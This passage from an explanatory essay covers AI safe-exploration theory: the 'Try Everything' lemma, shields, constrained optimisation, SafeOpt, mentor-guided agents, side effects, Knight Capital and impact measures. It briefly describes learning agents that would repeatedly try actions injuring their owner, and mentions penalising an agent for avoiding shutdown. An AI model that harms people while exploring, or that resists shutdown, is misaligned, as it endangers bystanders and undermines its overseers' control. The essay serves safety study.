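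The delay looks like learning, but the researchers couldn't inspect the software. Simple Q-learning from scratch probably doesn't explain it, because even a station that set a price every five minutes would have only about 105,000 periods a year to learn from. The stations may have used faster methods or programs already trained elsewhere. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but much weaker evidence that it does so by blind trial and error.

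### What a trial costs

If a narrow system keeps learning, it is safe from discovering a harmful use only for about as long as the necessary trials take. To calculate that time, multiply the number of trials by the length of each and divide by the number that can run at once. Training that takes 850,000 pricing periods would take about 2,300 years in one shop that changes its price daily. A thousand shops that pooled their results could finish in a little over two years, at best. A simulator can run the same training in a few seconds of computing.

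Training in a simulator transfers only partly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had worked out its own way of cooperating. With further training, Δ recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. Most of the learning can therefore happen before anyone connects the program to a real market. But a program can't learn to exploit an effect that the simulator leaves out, so a robot arm that practises in a simulated room without a lamp won't learn to use one.

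The consequences of a failed trial also matter. A shop loses money when it sets a bad price, and the owner may end the experiment early. A recommender system that keeps learning loses almost nothing when nobody clicks on a post, and its users supply the trials. The robots that learned their own bodies needed only a dozen or so real movements because they could do the rest in simulation.

Trial and error also depends on being able to start again. The circuit board could be reset and each game of hide-and-seek started afresh, but the vault door shuts after the robber enters one wrong code. If every trial has a 1% chance of ending the experiment for good, the chance of completing 1,000 trials is about 0.004%. The learning stops only after the irreversible event has happened, which is too late if the event is a robot arm hitting someone.

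How long the Go program takes to discover uses for its email account depends mainly on what its outputs do. Suppose it keeps learning and sends one message a second. If it has to type letter by letter at random, it would need more than six million years to try every ten-character message. If its owner gives it a menu of 1,000 ready-made emails, it can try them all in about 17 minutes.

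## Why an agent guaranteed to learn must try everything

Trial and error can only find a harmful use if the trials continue, and a learner may stop early. For example, the Bayesian agent that gave up on its new action could go on forever earning half the available reward. A designer might therefore want a guarantee that an agent will eventually act as well as possible, whatever the world is like. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent with this guarantee can't permanently give up on any course of action. If a course of action could destroy the agent or injure someone, the agent will keep trying it until the harm happens or is no longer possible.

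### Acting optimally from here on

The guarantee is known as asymptotic optimality, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version. Let V^π(h) be the discounted reward that an agent with history h can expect if it follows policy π, scaled so that the maximum reward at every step is worth 1. Let V*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. If hₜ is the history up to step t, the two versions are:

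Strong: V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1  
Weak: the average of this gap over steps 1 to t → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

The condition must hold in every environment of a given class. Cohen and colleagues use the class of all computable environments, which are those whose probabilities a program could calculate to any desired accuracy.

Suppose one slot machine pays out two-thirds of the time and another pays out one-third of the time. An agent plays the better machine except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it checks the other. It makes only 20 checks in the first million steps, so its average shortfall shrinks to zero and it meets the weak condition on these machines. It doesn't meet the strong one, because the expected shortfall at each check stays the same.

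Both versions measure an agent's performance only from its current position. If it enters a "hell" it can't leave, every policy does equally badly from then on, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and say it seems unavoidable for learners in worlds with traps.

### The argument for one more try

The theorem requires the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent can't reach a position where it gets near-maximal reward for ever. In symbols, the upper limit of V^π(hₜ) as t grows is below 1, with probability 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, a reward of 1 at every second step gives a value of only about 0.5. Without this assumption, an agent might find a way to get the maximum reward for ever, and it would then have no reason to explore.

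Now suppose that an agent with an email account can forward the whole inbox to every contact in a single action. It does this three times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. The proof shows that this is impossible for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent:

1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth time the agent forwards the inbox. From then on, it pays the maximum reward at every step.
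2. If the real world is computable, so is this one, since a program only has to simulate the real world, count the forwardings and change the rewards after the fourth. The guarantee therefore covers the second world too.
3. The agent never forwards the inbox a fourth time, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second world, forwarding the inbox once more is worth 1. The agent's own prospects stay below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption, so the gap between V* and V^π never closes.
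5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee.

By the same argument, the agent can't stop after any other number of tries. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer courses of action and call the result the "Try Everything" lemma. The lemma applies to any course of action that a program could carry out, for any fixed number of steps, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, the agent carries out each such course of action infinitely often.

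The guarantee covers the second world even if the agent gives it a probability of one in a trillion. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep pressing the button because that world might reward it, whereas AIXI with the dogmatic prior never presses because it is nearly certain that it is in a world that punishes pressing.

The theorem has a short proof. An event is within reach if a situation keeps recurring in which some course of action would cause the event with probability at least ε. The agent keeps trying that course of action, and the chance that the event hasn't happened after n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and 0.7% after 500, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. So with probability 1, the event either happens or stops being within reach.

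The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the situation has to recur in a fraction of all steps that does not shrink to zero. A situation that arises every Monday meets this condition, but one that arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on becomes too rare.

### Three agents that never stop exploring

Cohen and colleagues discuss three such agents: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. All three satisfy the lemma even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

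Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and was originally a method for problems like the slot machines. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to a much wider range of worlds. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. It picks one possible world at random, giving each world a chance equal to the probability it currently assigns to it.
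2. It follows the best policy for that world until the remaining rewards hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight.
3. It updates its probabilities using what it observed.

Suppose this agent's old action earns 0.5 points per step and it has a new button. The agent assigns a 5% probability to the button always earning 1 point per step, 15% to the button being a trap, and 80% to the button doing nothing. A Bayesian agent with the same beliefs and γ = 0.99 would not press the button, because a trap is too likely. The Thompson sampling agent has a 5% chance in each round of picking the world where the button earns points. It then acts as if that world were real and presses the button, ignoring the possibility of a trap. The chance that it presses the button within 100 rounds is 99.4%.

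Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected shortfall shrinks to zero. In his thesis, Leike showed that the agent isn't strongly optimal and left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues class it as such.

Whenever BayesExp expects to learn more than a certain amount, it explores for a long stretch, doing whatever it expects to be most informative. This threshold falls over time.

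*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is strongly optimal if it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. Inq plans "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to reveal as much as possible about which world it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition of m steps, the more likely it is to take the next step of it, up to a maximum probability of 1/(m²(m + 1)), which is ½ for one step and 1/36 for three. Inq decides afresh at every step, so the chance of choosing the same three-step expedition three times running is at most 1 in 46,656. Inq explores less often over time because it has only a finite amount to learn, but it never stops exploring for good.

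### A new actuator in the hands of such an agent

The theorem applies to any event, including one that doesn't affect the agent's reward. Suppose such an agent controls the robot arm. Its owner leans over the board every day, and some sequence of movements has at least a 1% chance of hitting the owner. The agent will keep trying that sequence as long as the opportunity recurs.

The agent may start with no concept of a person, but that gives its owner no lasting protection, because the proof doesn't depend on what the agent knows at the start. Experience doesn't protect the owner either, because even after a hundred collisions there is still a computable world in which the next one brings maximal reward forever.

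The harm may never happen, because the owner could first move the board or disconnect the arm, or the arm could break. If each try has a 1% chance of hitting the owner and a separate 4% chance of breaking the arm for good, the arm will hit the owner before it breaks in only about one case in five.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that an autopilot, for example, would have to lose much of its normal ability before it became unable to destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program.

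### How much this says about real systems

The theorem applies over infinite time, but an owner will lean over a board only a finite number of times. An agent can also try an action infinitely often while trying it less and less frequently, such as with probability 1/t at step t. At one step per second, it would make only about 41 tries in a period as long as the age of the universe. If each try had a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that the agent had caused none by then would still be about two in three.

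Many practical learners explore much faster because they act at random at a fixed rate. A program that acts at random on 1% of its steps, with 100 actions to choose from, randomly tries each action about once every 10,000 steps. If it takes one step per second, an action with a 1% chance of causing harm each time it is tried has a 99% chance of causing harm within 58 days. This program isn't guaranteed to learn in every computable world, but it still tries all 100 actions.

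Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of all three agents in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The three agents explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, Mentee, avoided the traps by leaving its exploration to a mentor who knew where they were.

No practical system can have the full guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for policies that don't use randomness by describing a world that runs the agent's program to predict its next action. The world gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other, so the agent always gets 0, although it could have gotten 1 at every step. If the policy is computable, so is this world, and the guarantee would have to cover it. Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on Inq that a simple change extends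 the proof to policies that use randomness.

If a real system's guarantee covers only a smaller class of worlds, the system might not have to try everything. The proof by Leike and colleagues works for any countable class that includes the true world. If the class contains only worlds where the button is useless or a trap, Thompson sampling never presses it and is still optimal. A narrow class can protect a system that learns, but the guarantee does not apply if the class leaves out the true world.

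### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means roughly that an agent can get from any state to any other. The theorem that competent agents contain world models and the most useful results about R-MAX both rely on an assumption of this kind. Leike uses "ergodic" more strictly, for environments where the agent will reach every state whatever policy it follows.

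In an ergodic world, trying everything is a sensible way to learn, because the agent can return from any bad state and use what it has learned. Researchers can then prove strong results about regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. Leike shows that if the agent loses less and less reward recovering from mistakes over time, and future rewards are weighted suitably, Thompson sampling's average regret per step shrinks to zero.

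Without such an assumption, no agent can be sure of this. The agent may have to guess, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's example of a starting state with only one good action. If it can't undo a wrong guess, its regret grows at every step for ever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

Plaut and colleagues write that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. In some work the agent is reset periodically, and in other work it is assumed that the agent can always return to where it was. Asymptotic optimality relies on the assumption less obviously, because it ignores whatever the agent has lost through past errors. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

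Theorists' methods often work even when their simplifying assumptions aren't quite true, but Cohen and colleagues argue that ergodicity is an exception. An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of random noise in its data often does only slightly worse than expected. An algorithm that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically, because it disregards the possibility of catastrophe.

People can make the assumption nearly true for a while, as parents do when they arrange a child's surroundings so that a fall might break an arm but not a neck. Leike's version does not protect anyone but the agent, because it requires only that the agent's reward can recover. If the robot arm injures its owner and a relative takes over the games, the agent may soon earn as much reward as before, which would count as recovery.

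## Bounding what a learning agent finds out

If an agent tries everything, it may eventually try a movement that injures its owner. Researchers on safe exploration look for ways to let an agent learn what an actuator does without causing its worst effects. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only by using knowledge from outside the learner. For a robot arm, that knowledge could come from anything between a penalty for each accident and a person who takes over the controls.

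### Putting a price on accidents

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost J_C(π) stays within a limit d:

J_C(π) ≤ d

Suppose each broken lamp counts as 1 and the limit is an average of 0.1 per game. Ignoring discounting, a policy that breaks a lamp in one game out of ten is within the limit. A limit of zero would forbid that policy, but an agent with no other information can learn that a movement breaks lamps only by breaking one.

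Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe a method designed to respect the limit throughout training. It changes the policy in small steps. At each step it uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of similar policies, then picks the one with the best predicted reward among those with an acceptable predicted cost. The predictions can be wrong, so the new policy may exceed the limit, but by no more than

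√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ restricts how much the policy can change in one step, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the excess is at most about 1.3. With γ = 0.99 it is at most 140, which is no guarantee, since an arm that broke a lamp at every step would have a total discounted cost of 100. Actual violations may be much smaller than the bound.

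People have to supply the limit, the cost signal and a starting policy that is already within the limit. The agent has a reason to avoid only the harms that the cost signal covers. If the owner included the lamp but not the cat, the arm may learn to avoid the lamp by swinging through the place where the cat sleeps.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield is a program that checks a learner's actions against a model of the environment and blocks those that could lead to a forbidden outcome. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Its valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open, while users draw off up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

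If the learner opened the valve at 94 litres, another 6 litres could flow in before it could close the valve again, filling the tank. The shield therefore blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also forces the valve open when the level gets too low. Within these limits, the learner can experiment with the timing to find the schedule that uses the least energy.

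For more complicated systems, an algorithm computes the limits by treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows. The shield permits an action only if it can still prevent disaster after that move.

A shield can also replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it, which works even if the policy's weights are frozen. The owner could therefore shield the Go program's arm without retraining the program. A correct shield restores action confinement for the outcomes it covers, because even a saboteur in control of the learner couldn't make the tank overflow.

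The shield's protection depends on the model. If the tank behaves in a way that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts the game as won, and the shield then permits every action. For example, a faulty valve that let in 3 litres a second could remove the protection entirely.

Engineers can describe a water tank in a few lines, but nobody has a comparable model of how people react to emails. So a shield that reliably restricts an email account to five approved addresses could still let the agent upset the people at those addresses.

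### Exploring only where there is a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposes a rule that lets an agent explore only if, whenever someone recalls it, it could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. Similarly, a learner pilot keeps a model helicopter close enough to the ground to land safely if anything goes wrong.

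The agent must also have a return policy that works given what it knows. Suppose that after some step, the way home is either up or left, with equal probability, and a wrong turn would be fatal. The step is unsafe because, although a way home exists, the agent doesn't know which it is, just as the robber in the vault didn't know the code.

Deciding whether any policy meets the safety level is NP-hard, so an exact check may take too long. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It rules out every unsafe policy and also some safe ones.

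They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could slide down slopes too steep to climb back up. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
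| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so caution improved exploration here. A safety level of 0.70 still accepts up to a 30% chance that the rover can't get back. At a safety level of 1, the rover couldn't explore at all.

The probabilities come from the agent's prior belief, which in this case was based on height measurements from a spacecraft orbiting Mars. The rule protects only the agent's ability to return. A robot arm that has just broken a lamp can still go back to its resting position, so preventing that kind of damage requires another safeguard, such as a measure of side effects.

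### Expanding from a known safe setting

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 to find good settings for a system without trying unsafe ones. It starts from at least one known safe setting and assumes that similar settings are similarly safe.

Suppose that the agent can choose the arm's speed with a numerical command, and a sensor gives each speed a safety score that must not fall below 0. Command 0 scores 1.0. The owner also knows that the score changes by at most 2 for each unit of the command. If the agent has measured command x, it can certify another command x′ when

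measured safety at x − 2 · |x′ − x| ≥ 0

The measurement at command 0 therefore certifies every command up to 1.0/2 = 0.5. The agent tries 0.5 and measures a safety of 0.8. Safety can't reach zero within the next 0.8/2 = 0.4 units, so the certified range now extends to 0.9. If the agent measures a safety of 0.1 at 0.9, the range grows by just 0.05, so the agent takes smaller steps as it gets closer to danger.

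Real sensors are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a lower bound on the score instead of the measurement. If the true score at 0.5 could be as low as 0.7, the agent can certify commands only up to 0.85.

Now suppose the owner is wrong about the rate, and the score falls by 4 per unit above command 0.5. It reaches 0 at command 0.7 and −0.8 at command 0.9, yet the method certifies 0.9 as safe. The earlier measurements don't reveal the error, because the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.8 over half a unit, a rate of 0.4.

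The owner could assume a rate of 10 to be safe, but the agent would then learn more slowly. If the score actually fell in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.8, the agent would need six trials instead of one to reach command 0.5. Measuring the rate first wouldn't solve the problem either because, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out, those measurements would also have to be safe.

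*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the idea to agents that move from place to place. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a new state only if it can certify that the state is safe and that the agent can get there and back safely. If the algorithm's assumptions hold, the agent will, with high probability, explore everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state. The algorithm requires advance knowledge of where each move leads and how quickly safety can change.

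In another test, which simulated a rover on Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't check for a return route got stuck, and one that didn't check slopes attempted an unsafe move. But the successful version used a simpler safety margin than the proof requires, because the required margin would have made the rover very cautious.

SafeOpt and its relatives calculate their lower bound as the predicted safety minus β times the uncertainty, and implementations often take this shortcut by setting β to 2 or another constant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) warn in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that this cancels the guarantee. In the 2024 paper, 2,862 of 10,000 runs of SafeOpt with β = 2 tried something unsafe, while none did with a valid β.

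The valid β depended on the RKHS norm, a measure of how irregular the safety function is. The researchers knew the norm because they had generated the function themselves. Fiedler and colleagues say engineers currently cannot derive a limit on it from what they usually know about a machine. The group prefers to rely only on a maximum rate of change, as in the example with the arm, and a limit on sensor noise. Engineers can sometimes get the rate from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the rate is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It presents an algorithm that overestimates the norm from data, with its own proof of safety.

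Safe sets work much better for motors than for emails. A slightly faster movement is usually only slightly more dangerous, whereas changing one letter in an email can reverse its meaning, as when "We will now pay" becomes "We will not pay."

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Mentee, the agent that avoided the traps in Cohen and colleagues' grid, never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from a mentor's actions, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands over control shrinks to zero.

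In the grid, the mentor moved at random except that it avoided the traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than its mentor and the three agents that explored by themselves.

A mentor, unlike a person asked to approve the agent's own plans, doesn't need to be able to recognise danger. Someone asked to approve a long series of commands might not notice that it would wipe a disk, but would be very unlikely to type the same series by chance.

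Mentee is safe only when it explores, though. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still enter a trap that it wrongly considers harmless.

### Pessimism with someone to ask

Cohen and Hutter (2020) address that weakness in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent adds possible worlds to a set, most probable first, until the total probability the agent assigns to them exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those worlds.

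Suppose the planner has an old action that earns 0.5 points and a new button. It assigns a 60% chance to the button earning 1 point and a 40% chance to it earning nothing. With β = 0.5, the planner considers only the world where the button earns 1 point, so it presses the button. With β = 0.95, it considers both worlds and doesn't press, because a press wastes a step in the worse one. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 would press the button.

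An agent this cautious could miss a lot, so it also has a mentor. It samples one possible world and one possible mentor policy from its current beliefs and estimates the reward the mentor would get. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

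The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the agent forwarding its whole inbox. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The proof reverses the argument that an agent must try everything:

1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent forwards the inbox, and pays nothing from then on.
2. Until that happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the second less probable relative to the first.
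3. If β is high enough, the second world stays on the agent's list. The worst case for forwarding the inbox is then zero reward.
4. The agent picks something with a better worst case. If there is nothing better, it asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the real world, and c is the second world's prior probability divided by w. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.999%.

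Pessimism doesn't require anyone to name the event in advance, which is a big advantage over cost signals and shields. But the agent's hypotheses must cover enough of the second world to represent the fact that it has forwarded an inbox. The Go program's hypotheses cover only board positions, and pessimism about those would not protect the inbox, so an agent with such narrow knowledge can't be made cautious in this way.

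The theorem also doesn't restrict an event after the first time it happens, so if the mentor forwards the inbox once, the agent may do it again. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, because the calculations are manageable only for very simple sets of possible worlds.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers test these methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), robots incur costs for things like touching hazards, leaving a safe area or moving too fast. The benchmark limits the average total cost, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual limit as 25, so a policy can pass while regularly touching hazards.

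In a similar set of tasks, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most algorithms struggled even to settle on a consistently safe policy, because their training oscillated near the limit.

Filters that block actions, as shields do, have done better. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero violations during training on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The filtered agent also earned at least as much reward as an agent trained with constrained policy optimization and one trained with no safety method. This required a valid filter, which checked actions by simulating what would follow. An agent whose filter only estimated the danger committed some violations, but significantly fewer than the two unfiltered agents.

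In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), researchers recorded 25,000 steps on real hardware, about ten minutes of operation, and trained a pessimistic policy on the recordings. The agent then improved on this policy through further practice and stayed within its safety limit throughout. It therefore started with some knowledge of the hardware, and whoever made the recordings had to avoid accidents without the agent's help.

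In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw several models of how the robot might behave and require the safety constraints to hold in all of them. They report safe exploration in simulation and on real robots. Drawing more models lowers the chance of missing a danger. If a plan is dangerous in 5% of the plausible models, there is a 36% chance that 20 independent draws include none of those models, and a 0.6% chance with 100 draws.

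A simulator is the safest place for an agent to learn, but it has to include whatever could go wrong. The policies in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned in simulation, then controlled a humanoid robot and a small drone without any practice on the real machines. In theory, the method has a high probability of meeting the constraints throughout learning, but the version used on the robots didn't satisfy all of the theory's assumptions.

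For language models, the most relevant recent result is a theorem about learning from human feedback, a common way to train them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which each update uses at most half of the safety margin the system can be confident it has. The guarantee extends to policies tried only for exploration, but it weakens with more updates. If the failure probability is 0.0001 per update, the theorem guarantees at least a 90% chance that 1,000 updates are all safe, but guarantees nothing for 10,000.

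### Who knows enough about the actuator?

Each of these methods relies on someone else to supply some of the knowledge the agent lacks, which can be much less than a full model of the actuator. The shield for the water tank needs no information about energy use, and the owner of the arm supplied only a safety score, one safe speed and a maximum rate of change. Engineers who have worked with valves or motors for decades can often provide such facts.

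They are harder to provide for a new actuator, or for an old one connected to something unfamiliar. Bird and Layzell's evolved radio shows how the method can fail even when experts use it. The experimenters guarded against mains hum but not against signals from nearby computers, and a shield designed with the same knowledge would have let those signals through.

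## Harm done in ignorance

The argument that ignorance protects depends heavily on its fourth premise, that harm which isn't deliberate is rare or small.

Suppose the Go program's arm breaks its owner's lamp. The program aims at this harm if it chooses the movement to break the lamp, perhaps to distract an opponent. It foresees and accepts the harm if it predicts the breakage but chooses the movement anyway because that is the quickest way to reach the stones. The harm is unforeseen if the program's world model doesn't predict it, for example because the model contains no lamp. A system that doesn't represent lamps can neither aim to break one nor steer around it.

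### A thousand commands

Imagine a new actuator with 1,000 commands, 5 of which do serious harm, and a system that has 200 occasions to use it. If the system fires commands at random, each has a 0.5% chance of doing harm. The chance of at least one serious harm is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The table compares this system with others, on the assumption that a harmful command is the most profitable choice one time in ten. That assumption affects only the result for the system whose world model includes the effects of its commands and which gives no weight to harm.

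| System | Average number of serious harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the actuator | 0 | 0% |
| Ignorant, fires a random command each time | 1 | 63% |
| Ignorant, picks one command at random and repeats it | 1 | 0.5% |
| Knows the effects, indifferent to harm | 20 | Almost 100% |
| Knows the effects, wants to do harm | 200 | 100% |
| Knows the effects, careful | 0 | 0% |

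The system that repeats one command resembles a policy whose most frequent output someone has rewired. Nearly all such systems are harmless, but one in 200 does harm every time it acts.

Knowledge makes an indifferent system more harmful than a random one only if harmful commands serve its goal best on more than one occasion in 200. How often they do depends on the task. Flooding a warehouse is rarely the quickest way to fetch a parcel, but driving through a flower bed may often be the quickest way across a garden. Training can also change how often this happens, as when it rewards a feed algorithm for promoting alarming posts.

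Even incomplete knowledge helps a careful system avoid harm. If it recognises four of the five harmful commands and chooses at random among the other 996, its chance of doing serious harm falls from 63% to 18%.

### Side effects of a task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and if nothing else affects the reward, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need penalties for shorted sockets, damaged walls and every other possible disruption.

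Amodei and colleagues attribute the broken vase to a wrong objective, which leads to harm even if the system has learned everything perfectly, so more knowledge wouldn't prevent it. They treat accidents caused by bad beliefs as a separate problem. For example, a cleaning robot experimenting with ways to mop might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A better world model could prevent that accident if the robot's objective counted the damage.

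They also expect side effects to be harmful on average. People have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to spoil the arrangement than to improve it.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that incomplete knowledge can cause side effects even when the objective is right. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds. Developers later added this information.

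A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. In South Korea, another caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, apparently mistaking it for dust. People noticed the hair problem only after the product reached homes in Asia. A side effect that is rare across all users can be common among people who live in a particular way, such as those who sleep on the floor.

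Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are bad enough to matter but not bad enough to make a company withdraw its product. Developers test for catastrophes before release but often overlook these lesser, more frequent harms. This is a conjecture, and their public collection of real cases can't show how common such harms are. If it is right, premise 4 is more plausible for catastrophes than for ordinary damage.

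They also distinguish seeing an effect from recognising it as harmful. A robot may see the scratch it has just made on a wall without knowing that people dislike scratches. To avoid such harm, it needs to know both what its actions do and which results people mind.

### Old code behind a reused flag

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital made a costly mistake with a control that it had given a new function. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the agency's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied:

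1. Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market to fill them. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had been traded and stopped Power Peg once an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.
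4. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending more orders because nothing told it to stop.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The router, SMARS, had no representation of Knight's losses, didn't aim at them and wasn't learning. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. The staff also lacked information. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

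SMARS was ordinary software, and one famous accident can't show how common such accidents are, but it does show that unforeseen harm can be very large if the actuator is fast and powerful. The case also fits Carlsmith's more modest view that the power a system already has limits the accidents it can cause, since SMARS didn't resist its operators. Knight could have reduced the harm SMARS was able to cause. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders.

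### What an impact measure must know

Some researchers want systems to avoid side effects without anyone having to list them. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward for the task − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent has reached, and b is a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The impact measure d is the difference between s and b, and λ is the weight given to d.

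Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by what the agent can no longer reach. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. Relative reachability is the average loss over all N states y:

d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose the arm's world has 20 states: ten arrangements of the stones with the lamp whole, and the same ten with it broken. The agent can reach all 20 while the lamp is whole but only ten once it is broken, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. With λ = 1, a shortcut worth 0.1 points doesn't justify breaking the lamp. A large enough reward can still justify an irreversible step, such as a cooking robot breaking eggs to make an omelette.

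If the agent's model leaves out the lamp, the 20 states become ten. The agent can reach all ten whatever happens to the lamp, so the penalty for breaking it is zero.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, gives the agent a set of extra goals. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

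λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose three extra goals have values of 10, 8 and 6 if the arm does nothing, and 2, 8 and 6 if it breaks the lamp. The change is 8 out of 24, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.22 points. Gains count as changes too, partly so that an agent is penalized for improving its prospects by avoiding shutdown.

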